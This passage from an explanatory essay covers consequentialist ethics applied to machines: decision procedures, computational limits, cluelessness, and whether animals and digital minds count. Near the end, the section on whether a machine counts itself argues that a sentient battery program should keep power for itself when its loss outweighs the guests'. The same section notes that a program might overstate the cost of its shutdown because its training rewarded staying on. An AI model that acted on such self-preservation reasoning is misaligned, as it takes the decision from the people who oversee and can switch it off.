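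If the software is judged by its own probabilities, it would again have an excuse if it were convinced that files never contain anything useful. On the evidence-based standard, that conviction is an excuse only if the evidence supports it. But if the software can neither access the file nor ask for it, its situation is more like Don's than Bob's, and prescribing drug A is right.

Mason asks what a *reasonable* agent would believe, meaning one who is rational enough and good enough at estimating probabilities. She doesn't require perfect rationality, because no real agent could meet that standard. Her test is harder to apply to software than to a doctor, because a program might search ten thousand papers in a few seconds, which nobody expects of a doctor. If "reasonable" means what a competent human would believe, the standard excuses software for missing a warning that it could have found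 easily. It is more natural to ask what the software could have found out in the time it had, and to count the time and computation spent searching as part of the outcome.

Mason also points out that the same question arises about values. Suppose the software correctly gives B a probability of 0.9 of being the cure but puts the value of John's death at only −5. It then calculates an expected value of 8.5 for drug B and prescribes it. With the original table's value of −1,000, the expected value would be −91. The software can therefore estimate the risk accurately and still endanger John by giving too little weight to his death.

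## The standard of rightness and the method of deciding

Jill's table had four options and two ways the facts might be, but most real choices involve many more of both. Suppose a program directs the only ambulance in a rural county, and six people call for help during an ice storm. What happens to them depends on which calls the ambulance answers and in what order. Those who recover will affect other people and animals, who will affect others in turn. Critics object that consequentialism requires an agent to calculate all these effects before acting, for every being and for all time, and that no agent can do this.

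The usual reply is that this objection mistakes a standard for a procedure. A *standard of rightness* is the condition that makes an act right, whether or not anyone can tell that the act meets it. A *decision procedure* is the method an agent uses to choose. The act-consequentialist formula gives a standard but not a decision procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with golf, in which the laws of physics determine where the ball goes, but golfers don't calculate forces before they swing.

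The classical utilitarians already distinguished the standard of rightness from the method of deciding. Bentham did not expect people to go through his calculation of pleasures and pains "previously to every moral judgment". Mill thought it a mistake to suppose that people should "fix their minds upon so wide a generality as the world". Sidgwick wrote that the end that supplies the criterion of rightness need not always be "the end at which we consciously aim". R. Eugene Bales set out the distinction in its modern form in 1971.

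Calculating is also an act with consequences. Suppose a full search for the best plan takes four minutes. The best plan would be worth 100 if the ambulance left at once, but only 70 after the delay. A simple rule, "go to the nearest life-threatening call", takes no time and leads to plans worth 85 on average. By the consequentialist standard, the county should install the rule.

### Two levels of thinking

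R. M. Hare based his account of moral reasoning in *Moral Thinking* (1981) on this idea. At the *intuitive* level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, without asking each time whether doing so is worthwhile. At the *critical* level, they ask which principles would be best to have and what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could think critically about every choice and would need no intuitive principles. He contrasted the archangel with a "prole" who could think only intuitively, and held that real people are somewhere in between.

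Peter Railton made a similar distinction in 1984. He used "subjective consequentialism" for the view that an agent should try to work out which act would do the most good and then do it, and "objective consequentialism" for the actual-value view. In his example, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife because she is feeling low. The fare would have done more good if given to a charity that digs wells, so the trip was wrong by the objective standard. But a man who could leave his wife unhappy whenever that would do more good might do less good over his life than Juan does, so a consequentialist can be glad that Juan isn't like that.

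The same thing can happen when the county's rule sends the ambulance to the nearer of two patients, although going to the other would have done more good. The county was right to adopt the rule, but the dispatch was wrong. A rule consequentialist, who thinks that the best rules also determine which acts are right, would say that the dispatch was right too. Hare and Railton still judge each act by its consequences, so an act can be wrong even when the best method of deciding recommends it.

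### Self-effacing and self-refuting

A standard of rightness can be true even if it implies that agents should choose by some other method. Such a standard is called *self-effacing*. Some opponents say that it refutes itself, but a claim refutes itself only if its truth would make it false, as with "no sentence has more than three words". The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is investment. The measure of a good investment is its total return, yet an investor may do best by buying an index fund and not trying to predict returns. If she does, the fund was a good choice because of its returns, so her success doesn't show that returns are the wrong measure.

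Complete self-effacement, where it would be best for everyone to forget the standard, is more troubling because nobody would be left to notice when a method had stopped working. Sidgwick suggested that an elite who were better at calculating might use the utilitarian standard privately while everyone else followed ordinary morality. Many readers find that sinister because the elite would have to hide what they were doing. The county needs no secrecy and can publish the dispatch rule, the reasons for choosing it and the record of how it performed.

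People can use the standard to choose between procedures and to revise them. This answers another complaint about the reply, that if the program follows the rule every night and never consults the standard, it seems to make no difference whether consequentialism is true. Suppose a flood closes a bridge, and "nearest" now means a forty-minute detour. Nothing in the rule shows that it needs changing, but someone who asks what happens to the patients will see that it does.

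This answer seems right, but it assumes we can tell which procedure has better consequences. If nobody can tell which single act has better consequences, it isn't obvious why this should be easier for procedures.

### Which reasons against calculating apply to a machine

Consequentialists usually advise people against calculating outcomes because people do it badly. Someone who wants to break a promise tends to conclude that breaking it is for the best. People also get tired, lose their temper and run out of time.

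Most of this doesn't apply to the dispatch program, which is no slower at the end of a shift and has no personal plans that could make a call seem less urgent. Its data can still introduce bias. If people in one village have learned not to bother calling, past records will understate the need there. A software mistake may also have wider effects than one person's error in reasoning, because forty counties might install the same program.

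Some reasons for following simple rules don't depend on the agent's weaknesses. Simple rules make an ambulance's actions predictable, so hospitals, crews and callers can plan better. This benefit is the same whether a person or a program applies the rules.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that a fast enough machine would come close to Hare's archangel, and these reasons don't depend on human failings.

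### Limits on computing

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem of size *n* is usually called *tractable* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and *intractable* if it must grow faster, for example by doubling with each item added.

Stenseke first assumes away the difficulty of prediction by giving the agent an *oracle*, an imaginary device that reports the value of any outcome in one step. If the agent can do only one of *n* things, it can easily use the oracle to evaluate each and pick the best. The problem is harder when acts can be combined, because the value of a plan isn't the sum of the values of its parts. For example, taking one patient to hospital may leave the ambulance close to another. The order of the acts also matters. When there is no pattern to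 exploit, the agent has to check every plan to be sure of finding the best one.

The table applies his formulas to the ambulance, assuming a computer that checks a billion ordered plans per second.

| Calls waiting | Possible sets of calls to answer | Possible plans, counting order | Time to check all ordered plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 | Less than a millionth of a second |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 | A hundredth of a second |
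| 15 | 32,767 | About 3.6 trillion | An hour |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 quintillion | 210 years |

Faster hardware is of limited help. A computer a thousand times as fast would take eleven weeks to deal with twenty calls and more than two thousand years to deal with twenty-three.

Without the oracle, the agent has to estimate probabilities. One common tool is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, with probabilities attached. Calculating the probability of an event in an arbitrary network, even approximately, is *NP-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe there is none. The calculation is quick for some networks, such as one in which ice leads to crashes, crashes to injuries and injuries to calls, with no other links.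 But a designer who simplifies a network to make it solvable may leave out a link that matters.

The hardest problems concern agents that see only part of their surroundings and make one choice after another. If the number of choices is limited, finding the best policy is possible in principle but generally intractable. If the future has no end date, the problem is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. This is particularly relevant to classical utilitarianism, in which consequences count however far in the future they occur.

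Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is reasonable if a perfect machine always finds the best option, whatever problem it faces. But the results concern worst cases and general methods, and he notes that small problems may be harmless. With four calls, the program can quickly check all 64 plans. He also concentrates on exact solutions, partly because anyone who accepts an approximation has to say how close is close enough. If the best plan is worth 100 and the approximation is worth 50, choosing the approximation might mean that someone dies who could have been saved.

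None of this counts against consequentialism as a standard, since a plan can be the best one even if no computer could find it. Stenseke acknowledges that the classical utilitarians didn't propose a strict procedure, but he proposes that a moral theory meant to guide an agent should pose problems the agent has the resources to solve. He asks how we could justify a theory in practice if it assumes unrealistic computations.

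A two-level consequentialist can largely accept the proposal, because only the rule guides the ambulance. The county can compare the rule with the full search by running both on last year's calls and seeing how well each does, without finding the best plan for every night. It should make that comparison in advance, because a program that stopped during an emergency to work out whether to run the full search would also lose time.

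### The Jeremy program

In the mid-2000s, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built a program that does use the utilitarian standard as a procedure. They named it Jeremy, after Bentham. For each act under consideration, it goes through the people the act would affect. It multiplies the intensity of each person's pleasure or displeasure by its duration and its probability, and adds up the results:

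> total for an act = sum, over everyone affected, of (intensity × duration × probability)

It then recommends the act with the highest total. This is a simple form of expected value in which each person has one possible pleasure or displeasure per act.

Suppose the ambulance driver is ill. A supervisor can either call in a driver who has the night off or rely on the next county's ambulance, which would take much longer to reach a patient. The supervisor rates intensity from −2 to 2, measures duration in days, and thinks there is a 0.2 probability that someone will need an ambulance.

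| Option | Driver | Possible patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call her in | −1 × 1 × 0.9 = −0.9 | −1 × 1 × 0.2 = −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Leave her at home | 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −2 × 3 × 0.2 = −1.2 | −0.4 |

Jeremy would recommend leaving her at home. If the supervisor thought the probability of an emergency was 0.5, the totals would be −1.4 for calling her in and −2.2 for leaving her at home, and Jeremy would recommend calling her in. The recommendation changes at a probability of 0.34.

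The arithmetic is trivial, but the supervisor has to supply the difficult parts. She lists the options and the people affected, then estimates how strong each person's pleasure or displeasure will be, how long it will last and how likely it is. If the driver's dog will be miserable alone, that affects the result only if she thinks to include the dog. A patient's death is hard to enter because the dead feel no displeasure, so she would have to enter the pleasure the patient would have felt by living longer.

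Later programs shared some of these limits. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues surveyed 48 designs for machines that apply ethical principles and classed nine, including Jeremy, as consequentialist. About three-quarters of all the designs needed the user to prepare the input in some way. More than half had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios, and Jeremy had none. The field had no benchmarks or agreement on correct outputs, and researchers rarely released their code.

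Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 works and found that computer scientists discussed utilitarianism much more than some other principles. But many papers referred to "consequentialism" without saying which kind. Woodgate and Ajmeri point out that a programmer also needs a definition of welfare before applying such a principle. Jeremy's builders specified both by choosing Bentham's version.

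### Cluelessness

The supervisor's estimates cover a few days, but the consequences of her choice continue for much longer. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman argued that these long-term consequences are a serious problem for the standard of rightness itself.

1. Many ordinary acts change who will later be born.
2. Those people and their descendants will have effects far larger in total than the effects the agent can foresee.
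3. The agent has no evidence about whether these larger effects will be better if it takes one option or another.
4. So the agent has no good reason to believe that any option has the best consequences overall.

Which child a couple conceives depends on which sperm reaches the egg, and a slight delay can change that. An ambulance that holds up traffic for a minute may therefore change who exists a century later. In one of Lenman's examples, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler.

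J. J. C. Smart suggested that the remote effects of an act fade like ripples on a pond. If Lenman is right about births, these effects grow instead, because each new person affects the timing of other conceptions.

The reply that consequentialism is only a standard doesn't remove this problem. On the actual-value view, the county should choose the dispatch rule whose consequences would be best, but its records cover only what happened to last year's patients. If the effects on those patients are a tiny part of the total, the records are almost no evidence about which rule is better. The standard could then no longer help us choose procedures, though its ability to do so was the answer to the complaint that it is idle.

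The expected-value view has a better answer, which Hilary Greaves developed in "Cluelessness" (2016). She distinguishes *simple* cases from *complex* ones. In a simple case, the ambulance can reach a patient by the north road or the south road, and the north road is two minutes faster. Either route will delay some drivers and change which children they have. But for every story in which taking the north road leads to a future tyrant, there is an equally plausible story in which taking the south road does. Greaves argues that we should give the two stories equal probability. The remote effects then cancel out in the expected values, so the north road is better because it is faster. Lenman had rejected this kind of appeal to equal probabilities, and the general principle behind it does lead to contradictions when there are several ways to divide up the possibilities. Greaves thinks a restricted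 version is safe when the two stories match as closely as they do here.

In complex cases, we have some reason to expect large effects in one direction and different reasons to expect them in the other. Suppose a charity can save children's lives by giving out mosquito nets. This may increase the population, or parents may have fewer babies once more of their children survive. A larger population may bring more inventions or put more strain on resources, and it will also change how many animals people farm and how many live in the wild. Nothing guarantees that the good and bad effects cancel out.

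If the nets have foreseeable benefits of 50, and reasonable people could put the expected value of the remote effects anywhere from −400 to 600, then the total is anywhere from −350 to 650. The evidence doesn't settle whether providing the nets is better than doing nothing, and the expected-value view may not determine which option is right. Most large decisions seem more like the mosquito nets than the two roads, so Greaves's answer to Lenman doesn't cover many of the most important choices.

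### Whether there is a fact about what would have happened

Lenman's argument, like the actual-value view, mostly treats the distant consequences of each option as facts that we don't know. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) argues that in most cases there are no such facts.

His example is a person who helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. Going to the pub never happened, so it has no consequences, and to compare the two acts we have to ask what *would* have happened if the person had gone. Suppose somebody would have tossed a coin that evening. It would be absurd to insist that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. If births and much else depend on chance in the same way, there is no single history that would have followed.

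Hájek argues that the problem remains even in a deterministic world, where the state at one time fixes everything later. "If you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify whether you would have arrived 17 or 18 milliseconds after a certain second, and on the view that tiny differences change who is born, that difference could make the following centuries very different. Specifying the exact arrival wouldn't be enough, because what follows depends on the state of the whole world, not just on one person.

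Even if there were facts about each millisecond, people couldn't use them, because nobody can choose to walk through a door at the 17th millisecond instead of the 18th. Hájek calls this *clumsiness*. There is a fact about what would follow from an option only if we describe the option so precisely that no person could choose it. The dispatch program is less clumsy than a person because it can select the millisecond at which it sends a message, but it can't select the millisecond at which the driver releases the brake.

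Some philosophers believe there are facts of the kind Hájek denies. They point out that "this coin will land heads" can be true today even if the toss is a matter of chance, and they think a claim about how an untossed coin would have landed can be true in the same way. Hájek replies that we can wait to see how the real coin lands, and that the landing makes the prediction true. Nothing comparable would make a claim about the untossed coin true. This seems a strong reason for doubt, though not a proof.

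A defender of the actual-value view could count only effects that are near and not very specific. It seems true enough, for example, that the patient would have reached hospital within an hour if the ambulance had gone. But Hájek gives a case that is a problem even for this restricted view. A psychopath considers connecting a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. If he connected it, billions of people might die, but it isn't true that they would. The defender can reply that billions *would* face a risk of death, which is bad. But this counts only the badness of being at risk, and most of what is wrong with connecting the device is that everyone might be killed.

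Hájek's solution is the expected-value view, using either the objective chances of each outcome or the probabilities a reasonable agent would assign. His reason is unrelated to Jill's ignorance. He adds that any moral theory that gives some weight to long-term consequences needs a similar repair.

He also thinks that probabilities help with cluelessness. If we drop balls through a board full of pegs, we can't predict where any one ball will land, but we know moving the starting point to the left will move the whole heap to the left. He thinks we can similarly be almost certain that giving to charity has a higher expected value than going on a killing spree, even though we can't trace the effects of either.

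The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we can watch the balls land as often as we like, but nobody has watched the effects of a thousand killings over ten thousand years. Hájek admits that his claim is harder to support for acts like these and that many cases will have no clear answer. He prefers to call those cases "indeterminate" rather than call the agent "clueless", because the agent isn't missing a fact that anyone else could supply.

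### What better prediction could change

Better forecasts would help most with near effects. If the supervisor learned that the roads would freeze at midnight, she might raise the probability of an emergency above 0.34 and call in the driver. Better evidence could also narrow the range in some complex cases. Research on how parents respond when fewer children die would be directly relevant to the mosquito nets. If it narrowed the range for the remote effects to between −40 and 100, the nets would be worth at least 10.

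The distant future is harder to predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If they double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days. Predicting which children people would have in a hundred years would pose a similar problem. In Greaves's simple cases, the agent doesn't need that information on the expected-value view, but on the actual-value view it would remain ignorant of almost everything that matters.

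Prediction would not shorten the search through the ambulance's plans, because the figures for that search are already based on an oracle that predicts every outcome perfectly. It also could not reveal how an untossed coin would have landed if there is no fact about it. Jeremy's user would still have to decide whether to score a driver's lost evening as −1 or −2, which is a question about how to measure what people feel.

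## Why every sentient being would count

The supervisor who used Jeremy could have ranked outcomes only by how the people of her county fare, ignoring the driver's dog, and still applied the act-consequentialist formula correctly.

Suppose a winter storm cuts an island off from the mainland grid, and a program decides how to use the charge left in the island's battery. It can either heat a house for ten guests who will otherwise spend a cold night, or run the fans in a shed where two hundred pigs will otherwise struggle for air. The program should heat the house if V covers only humans, but it should probably run the fans if V also covers pigs. Both rankings are consequentialist, so anyone who thinks the pigs count has to argue for that separately.

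### The argument from Bentham and Singer

The usual argument starts from a passage Bentham published in 1789. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1986) develops the argument for readers who already believe in human equality.

1. Suffering is bad for whoever suffers, and this is a reason against any option that causes it.
2. Like suffering in two beings gives equally strong reasons, unless there is a relevant difference between them.
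3. Species is not a relevant difference, and neither is intelligence or the ability to speak.
4. Some animals other than humans suffer.
5. So their suffering counts as much as like suffering in humans.

The conclusion applies the principle of *equal consideration*, which is that equal interests get equal weight, whoever has them. A being's interests are the things that make its life go better or worse. Singer uses Richard Ryder's word "speciesism" for giving extra weight to the interests of one's own species.

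An egoist will resist the second premise. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) argues that if I pursue happiness for its own sake, I can't consistently hold that only mine is valuable, because a good reason doesn't depend on who is reasoning. But the egoist can answer that everyone has reason to pursue their own happiness, and that rule applies to everyone alike. The second premise therefore expresses a commitment to impartiality that logic alone doesn't establish. People who think a stranger's pain matters as much as a neighbour's have already accepted most of that commitment.

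The fourth premise is a factual claim. In *Do Animals Feel Pain?*, Harrison (2009) finds it curious that people have treated Bentham's question "Can they suffer?" as merely rhetorical. Researchers now look for signs such as whether an injured animal nurses its wounds or responds to painkillers, a method New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo describes in an interview (Examining Ethics, *Jeff Sebo*, 2025). No single sign is proof, but each can raise the probability that the animal feels pain.

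### Equal treatment and equal lives

A program that gave pigs' interests equal weight wouldn't have to treat pigs and people the same way. Singer argues in *Animal Liberation Now* (2023) that concern for children requires teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may require no more than leaving them with other pigs. It also makes no sense to ask whether pigs have a right to vote, since they aren't able to vote.

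Equal consideration doesn't imply that all lives have equal value. Singer mentions the view that killing a human is wrong partly because most humans are aware of their existence over time and have plans for the future. If pigs have no such plans, they lose less by dying. But anyone who relies on this view has to accept, as the philosopher Michael Tooley did, that killing a human infant is in itself less serious than killing certain higher mammals.

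Bentham objected to tormenting animals but saw nothing wrong in killing them for food, because they don't dread their deaths far in advance and usually die faster at our hands than in nature. But his remark that animals are "never the worse for being dead" is hard to reconcile with his hedonism. A pig that would have had two more pleasant years loses that pleasure when it is killed, and total pleasure falls unless another pig takes its place.

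### Species and moral agency

Many people would reject the third premise because they think humans come first simply for being human. John Basl replies with a thought experiment in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*. If we gave a chimpanzee mental capacities equal to ours, even a keen defender of animal experiments would have to give it the same protection as a human. A being has *moral standing* if its interests count for their own sake, and the thought experiment shows that a being can have full moral standing without being human. But it doesn't rule out that being human is also enough for full moral standing.

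On that view, a being has moral standing if it belongs to a class whose members typically have the important capacities, so a permanently unconscious human would count. Ladak (2023), in *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, finds this view arbitrary, because the capacities are what matter and the class is only a rough guide to who has them. The view may also include more than its supporters want. If classes needn't be biological, a very simple program could gain standing by belonging to the same class as a sophisticated one.

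Others compare favouring humans to favouring one's family. Basl agrees that parents have good reason to save their own child before a stranger, but he denies that this makes the child a more important being. Like Abe's promise, such loyalty requires a ranking that varies with the agent. It also fits the island program poorly, because the program doesn't belong to a species and any loyalty it showed to humans would be its owners'.

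Another proposal is that only moral agents count, or that they count for more. Kantians have often held that moral value comes from beings who can reflect on their preferences and ask whether everyone could act on them. Social contract theorists think morality rests on agreements, which pigs can't make. A consequentialist has little reason to accept either view as a limit on V. Being able to keep promises doesn't make a cold night worse for the guests. It does make them easier to cooperate with, but the outcome already includes the benefits of that.

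### Humans with limited capacities

Making moral consideration depend on a capacity that pigs lack seems to exclude some humans too. Bentham pointed out that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Can They Suffer?* (2022) presents his argument as a challenge to either accept that all suffering deserves equal consideration or find a difference between all humans and all other animals that justifies treating them differently.

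Singer asks whether a scientist who would experiment on an animal to save many lives would be willing to use an orphaned human infant instead. Adult cats and apes are more aware of what is happening to them than the infant is and, as far as we can tell, at least as sensitive to pain. Singer considers it discrimination if the scientist would use only the animal.

The scientist might say that the infant will develop further. Singer replies that a fetus has the same potential, as do an egg and sperm considered together, so consistency would require opposing abortion and perhaps contraception. The part about the egg and sperm is weak, because defenders of potential usually require the being to remain the same individual as it develops, and, as Ladak notes, people don't usually think an egg or a sperm is the same individual as the later adult. But Singer also mentions humans with severe and irreversible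 brain damage, who lack that potential.

Some critics, including the philosopher Eva Kittay, think such comparisons misunderstand human dignity. Singer answers that anyone who appeals to dignity must still explain why every human has it and no elephant does.

The argument is limited because it only requires consistency, and someone could be consistent by caring less about infants instead of more about pigs. Hardly anyone wants to do that, so the argument persuades people, but it relies on their conviction that infants matter. It will not persuade someone who thinks infants matter *because* they are human. Bentham argues more directly that a baby's pain matters because it hurts, whatever the baby can or can't do.

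### Ranking beings by what they do for others

In *Moral status, suffering, and compassion*, Braus (2025) gives consequentialists a different reason to put humans first. He argues that a being's moral status should depend both on its capacity to suffer and on how reliably it reduces suffering. Honeybees and mosquitoes may be equally sentient, but bees pollinate plants that feed many other animals, while mosquitoes spread disease. On his view, if we had to exterminate a population of one or the other, we should spare the bees.

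Braus thinks humans have a unique instinct to relieve suffering, even in strangers and other species, so they deserve a higher status than other animals. But individuals vary. He imagines angels who can suffer as much as humans and are far better at helping. They would rank above us, but if a disease made them cruel, their status would fall below zero, and others could confine or even kill them. Similarly, if a lifeboat can't hold both a guide dog and a violent psychopath, he would keep the dog.

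A consequentialist can reach these plausible verdicts without ranking anyone. The outcome of saving the psychopath already includes the harm to his future victims. Giving people a higher or lower status as well would count the same effects twice. Suppose the island program can heat only the doctor's flat or a farmer's. A cold night would reduce the doctor's welfare by 10 and her patients' total welfare by 15, because she would be too ill to work. It would reduce the welfare of the farmer, who is frail, by 30. Heating the farmer's flat is better, since it prevents a loss of 30 instead of 25. If we doubled the doctor's own loss because she is so useful, the total for her flat would rise to 35 and the program would heat it, even though nobody would suffer the extra 10.

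Braus could reply that "status" is only a summary of a being's effects on others. He could then keep his verdicts, but they would give no reason to think a human's pain counts for more than a pig's.

Braus's treatment of humans with limited capacities has a similar problem. He gives them a higher status than animals because their families, carers and concerned strangers would suffer otherwise. Their protection then depends on other people's distress, most of which Singer excluded by choosing an orphan as his example. It is also doubtful that humans as a whole would keep their high rank, because Braus holds that people who knowingly support factory farming lose status, and that could apply to a great many people.

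### Insects, fetuses and digital minds

Singer draws the boundary at sentience because he thinks a being without it has no interests to consider. A mouse has an interest in not being tormented because it will suffer, whereas a stone kicked along the road has no interests to harm. The boundary is clear in principle, but it is often hard to tell whether a being is sentient.

Suppose there is also a cricket farm on the island. Sebo told Examining Ethics that if there is a realistic chance that such beings matter, we should give them at least a little weight. Some critics accept this reasoning about scientific risks but not about ethics, because they think ethics only expresses our own values. Sebo replies that we can also be unsure what our values would be after reflection. Others worry that plants, fungi and microscopic organisms will qualify as well. He accepts that they might, but thinks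 we can develop ways to consider them without being overwhelmed. The island program could keep track of more beings than a person could, but it would still need a weight for each cricket, which depends on the probability that crickets are sentient and on how much they can feel.

If a fetus can't yet feel anything, nothing that happens to it is bad for it at that moment, but a consequentialist still has to count the later effects. Poisoning a pregnant woman, for example, may cause her child pain years later. Abortion is different because there may be no later child. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare, including that of people who might exist, has to count the happiness the child would have had. The same reasoning applies to a couple who decide not to conceive, so on this view the loss doesn't depend on whether the fetus already has moral standing.

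Digital minds, if any exist, would count under the same conditions as animals. Basl argues that an artificial consciousness with a mental life much like ours would be our moral equal, whatever it was made of. The material a mind runs on is no more relevant than its species, unless the material affects whether the mind can feel.

### Machines with goals but no feelings

Suppose a computer on the island runs a program that has spent months designing a bridge. The program has goals and makes plans, but it isn't sentient. If the battery program cuts the computer's power, the bridge program will never finish its design. Philosophers disagree about whether this could be bad for the bridge program itself.

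The disagreement is about which capacities are enough for moral standing. David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious but never feel anything good or bad, while Shelly Kagan imagines a civilisation of robots that have complex plans but no consciousness. The table compares three possible requirements.

| Being | Must feel good or bad | Must be conscious and have preferences | Complex goals are enough |
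|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Mind that sees colours and does nothing else | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Vulcan with preferences | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| Kagan's robots | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |

Chalmers takes consciousness to be enough for a being to count, so he would presumably include the mind that only sees colours. Basl excludes that mind because nothing matters to it. He would exclude, for the same reason, a being that felt the sensation we call pain but had no aversion to it.

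Chalmers thinks it would clearly be wrong to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work. Kagan thinks it would be morally horrendous to capture one of his robots and dissect it while its mother pleads with us to stop. Ladak points out that Kagan's story is so emotional that we can't tell whether we are responding to the robots' plans or to the mother's pleas.

Other examples involve harm that nobody feels. Erica Neely argues that stepping on the foot of someone who can't feel pain harms them if they don't want to be stepped on. Ladak thinks a person is worse off if their partner cheats on them, even if they never find out. Oscar Horta has the opposite reaction to a similar case, in which a stranger tells you that she wants to become a doctor. Years later you still hope that she succeeded, and she did, but you never learn of it. He finds it implausible that her success benefits you.

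Neely's and Ladak's examples suggest that a sentient being's welfare can depend on things it doesn't experience. But the victims in both are people with feelings, so the examples don't show that a being without feelings has any welfare. David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum argue that such a being has none, because nothing can go better or worse from its point of view. Ladak is unsure. He thinks a being's interests count if they matter *to* that being, which plausibly includes Vulcans and may include Kagan's robots.

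On a hedonist ranking, losing the bridge design is neither good nor bad for the program that was working on it. A consequentialist who measures welfare by whether preferences are satisfied can't dismiss the loss without explaining why preferences count only in beings that have feelings.

In Ladak's worked example, an undecided person is 70 per cent confident that only sentient beings count and 30 per cent confident that some non-sentient machines do too. Damaging a particular machine is worth 1 on the first view and −10 on the second, while sparing it is worth −1 on the first and 0 on the second.

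> Damage it: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3
>
> Spare it: 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.7

Sparing the machine is better, and with these values it remains better as long as your confidence in the second view is above one in six. But the calculation assumes that we can compare losses across moral theories, which some philosophers deny.

Hooker thinks we could have duties to machines even if they have no welfare. If a household robot acts for reasons and can explain them, he argues, its owner may not lock it in a closet against its will during a holiday, as long as it behaves properly. He gives the Kantian argument that a person who overrides another agent for certain reasons implicitly accepts that others may override him for the same reasons. This argument gives a consequentialist nothing to add to V, and Hooker doubts that machines as we normally conceive them are similar enough to living beings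 for us to have utilitarian duties to them.

In 2014, Basl argued that we could ignore the interests of the machines of the time, because there was no evidence that they were conscious and, even if they had attitudes, nobody could tell what those attitudes were. Programs can now describe their supposed preferences fluently, but these descriptions are weak evidence of feelings, since a program trained on human writing might produce them whether or not it felt anything.

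### Whether the machine counts itself

The island program also runs on the battery. If it isn't sentient, its shutdown matters only through its effects on others, though these could be large if nobody else can manage the power.

If the program is sentient, equal consideration requires it to count itself exactly as it counts everyone else. Singer quotes Bentham's formula "Each to count for one and none for more than one", which means the program may not give itself less weight than others, or more. If running on low power would reduce the program's welfare by 5 and spare the guests a total loss of 4, the program should keep the power. Most people think that we may give up something for others even when we lose more than they gain. Act consequentialism doesn't allow this unless the sacrifice has further good effects. A sentient machine built to ignore its own suffering would therefore sometimes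 choose the wrong option.

It would be unwise to let the program decide whether it is sentient. A program with no feelings might estimate that it would lose a lot by being switched off, because of a programming error or because its training rewarded it for staying on. On the expected-value view, the program's own estimate is only part of the evidence.

### Teaching a machine whose interests count

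Some researchers hope that a very powerful AI could learn what to value instead of having its programmers rank outcomes for it. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which the AI would model what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and had longer to reflect, and would act on the wishes that converged. It would include only the wishes of existing humans, so animals would count only to the extent that those idealised humans cared about them.

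Adrià Moret thinks that extrapolating only humans' wishes is unfair in the same way as extrapolating only men's. Idealised men might care about women a great deal, but women would have no guarantee of it. Animals would be at greater risk, given how people treat them now. A civilisation that spread through space could also create enormous numbers of suffering animals or digital minds. Moret therefore proposes that the AI extrapolate the wishes of every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

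The AI would count future beings once they existed. If it instead tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after its choice, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with simple wishes and satisfy those wishes.

Yudkowsky objects that animals' wishes are very different from ours and might lead the AI to do things we wouldn't like. Predators, for example, want to hunt. Moret replies that their prey would be included too, and that the desire to avoid intense suffering is probably the strongest desire a sentient being can have.

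The proposal assumes that we can make sense of what a squirrel would want if it knew more and thought faster. But a creature that could reflect on its values might want quite different things, so the answer may not still be about the squirrel. Moret answers that existing humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either. A ranking based on welfare would avoid this problem, because it depends only on what is good or bad for the squirrel as it is.

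Roger Dearnaley argues that including all animals would have consequences people could not accept. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, so if each has the same moral worth as a human, ants outweigh humanity by a factor of a few million. The resources that support one person could support millions of ants, so a powerful AI maximizing total welfare would reduce the human population to almost nothing. Giving more weight to larger brains doesn't help much if the weight grows with the logarithm of the number of connections between brain cells, because a human then gets about 14 units and an ant about 8.

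Dearnaley then tries weighting animals by the resources they need, but the AI would have to feed predators substitutes for their prey, protect the prey, and provide birth control for every species. He concludes that such a system is impractical without extremely advanced technology, and that animals should count only because humans care about them.

His argument assumes that every individual has equal worth, but equal consideration gives equal weight only to equal interests. An ant, for example, has no interest in an education. If an ant's interests amount to less than about one 2.5-millionth of a person's, all the ants together matter less than all the people. But nobody has shown that an ant's interests are that small, so the objection still has some force. The argument for shrinking the human population also assumes that new ants can make up for missing people. Someone who doesn't add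 up welfare across possible populations can reject that assumption.

Dearnaley and Moret also disagree about what would count against including animals. Dearnaley thinks humans are free to grant or withhold moral standing for animals, depending on the kind of society they want for their descendants. He would therefore treat it as decisive if most people would hate the result of including them. Moret points out that if people in an earlier century had decided whom to include, they would have excluded many powerless humans because including them seemed unacceptable.

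Human resistance could still matter because of its effects. Moret accepts that trying to include animals might provoke a backlash that left them worse off, and that a faulty attempt might lead to huge numbers of digital minds whose suffering goes undetected. So the AI's builders could believe that every sentient being counts and still give the AI a narrower aim for the sake of the animals and digital minds.

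## Comparing and adding up welfare across kinds of beings

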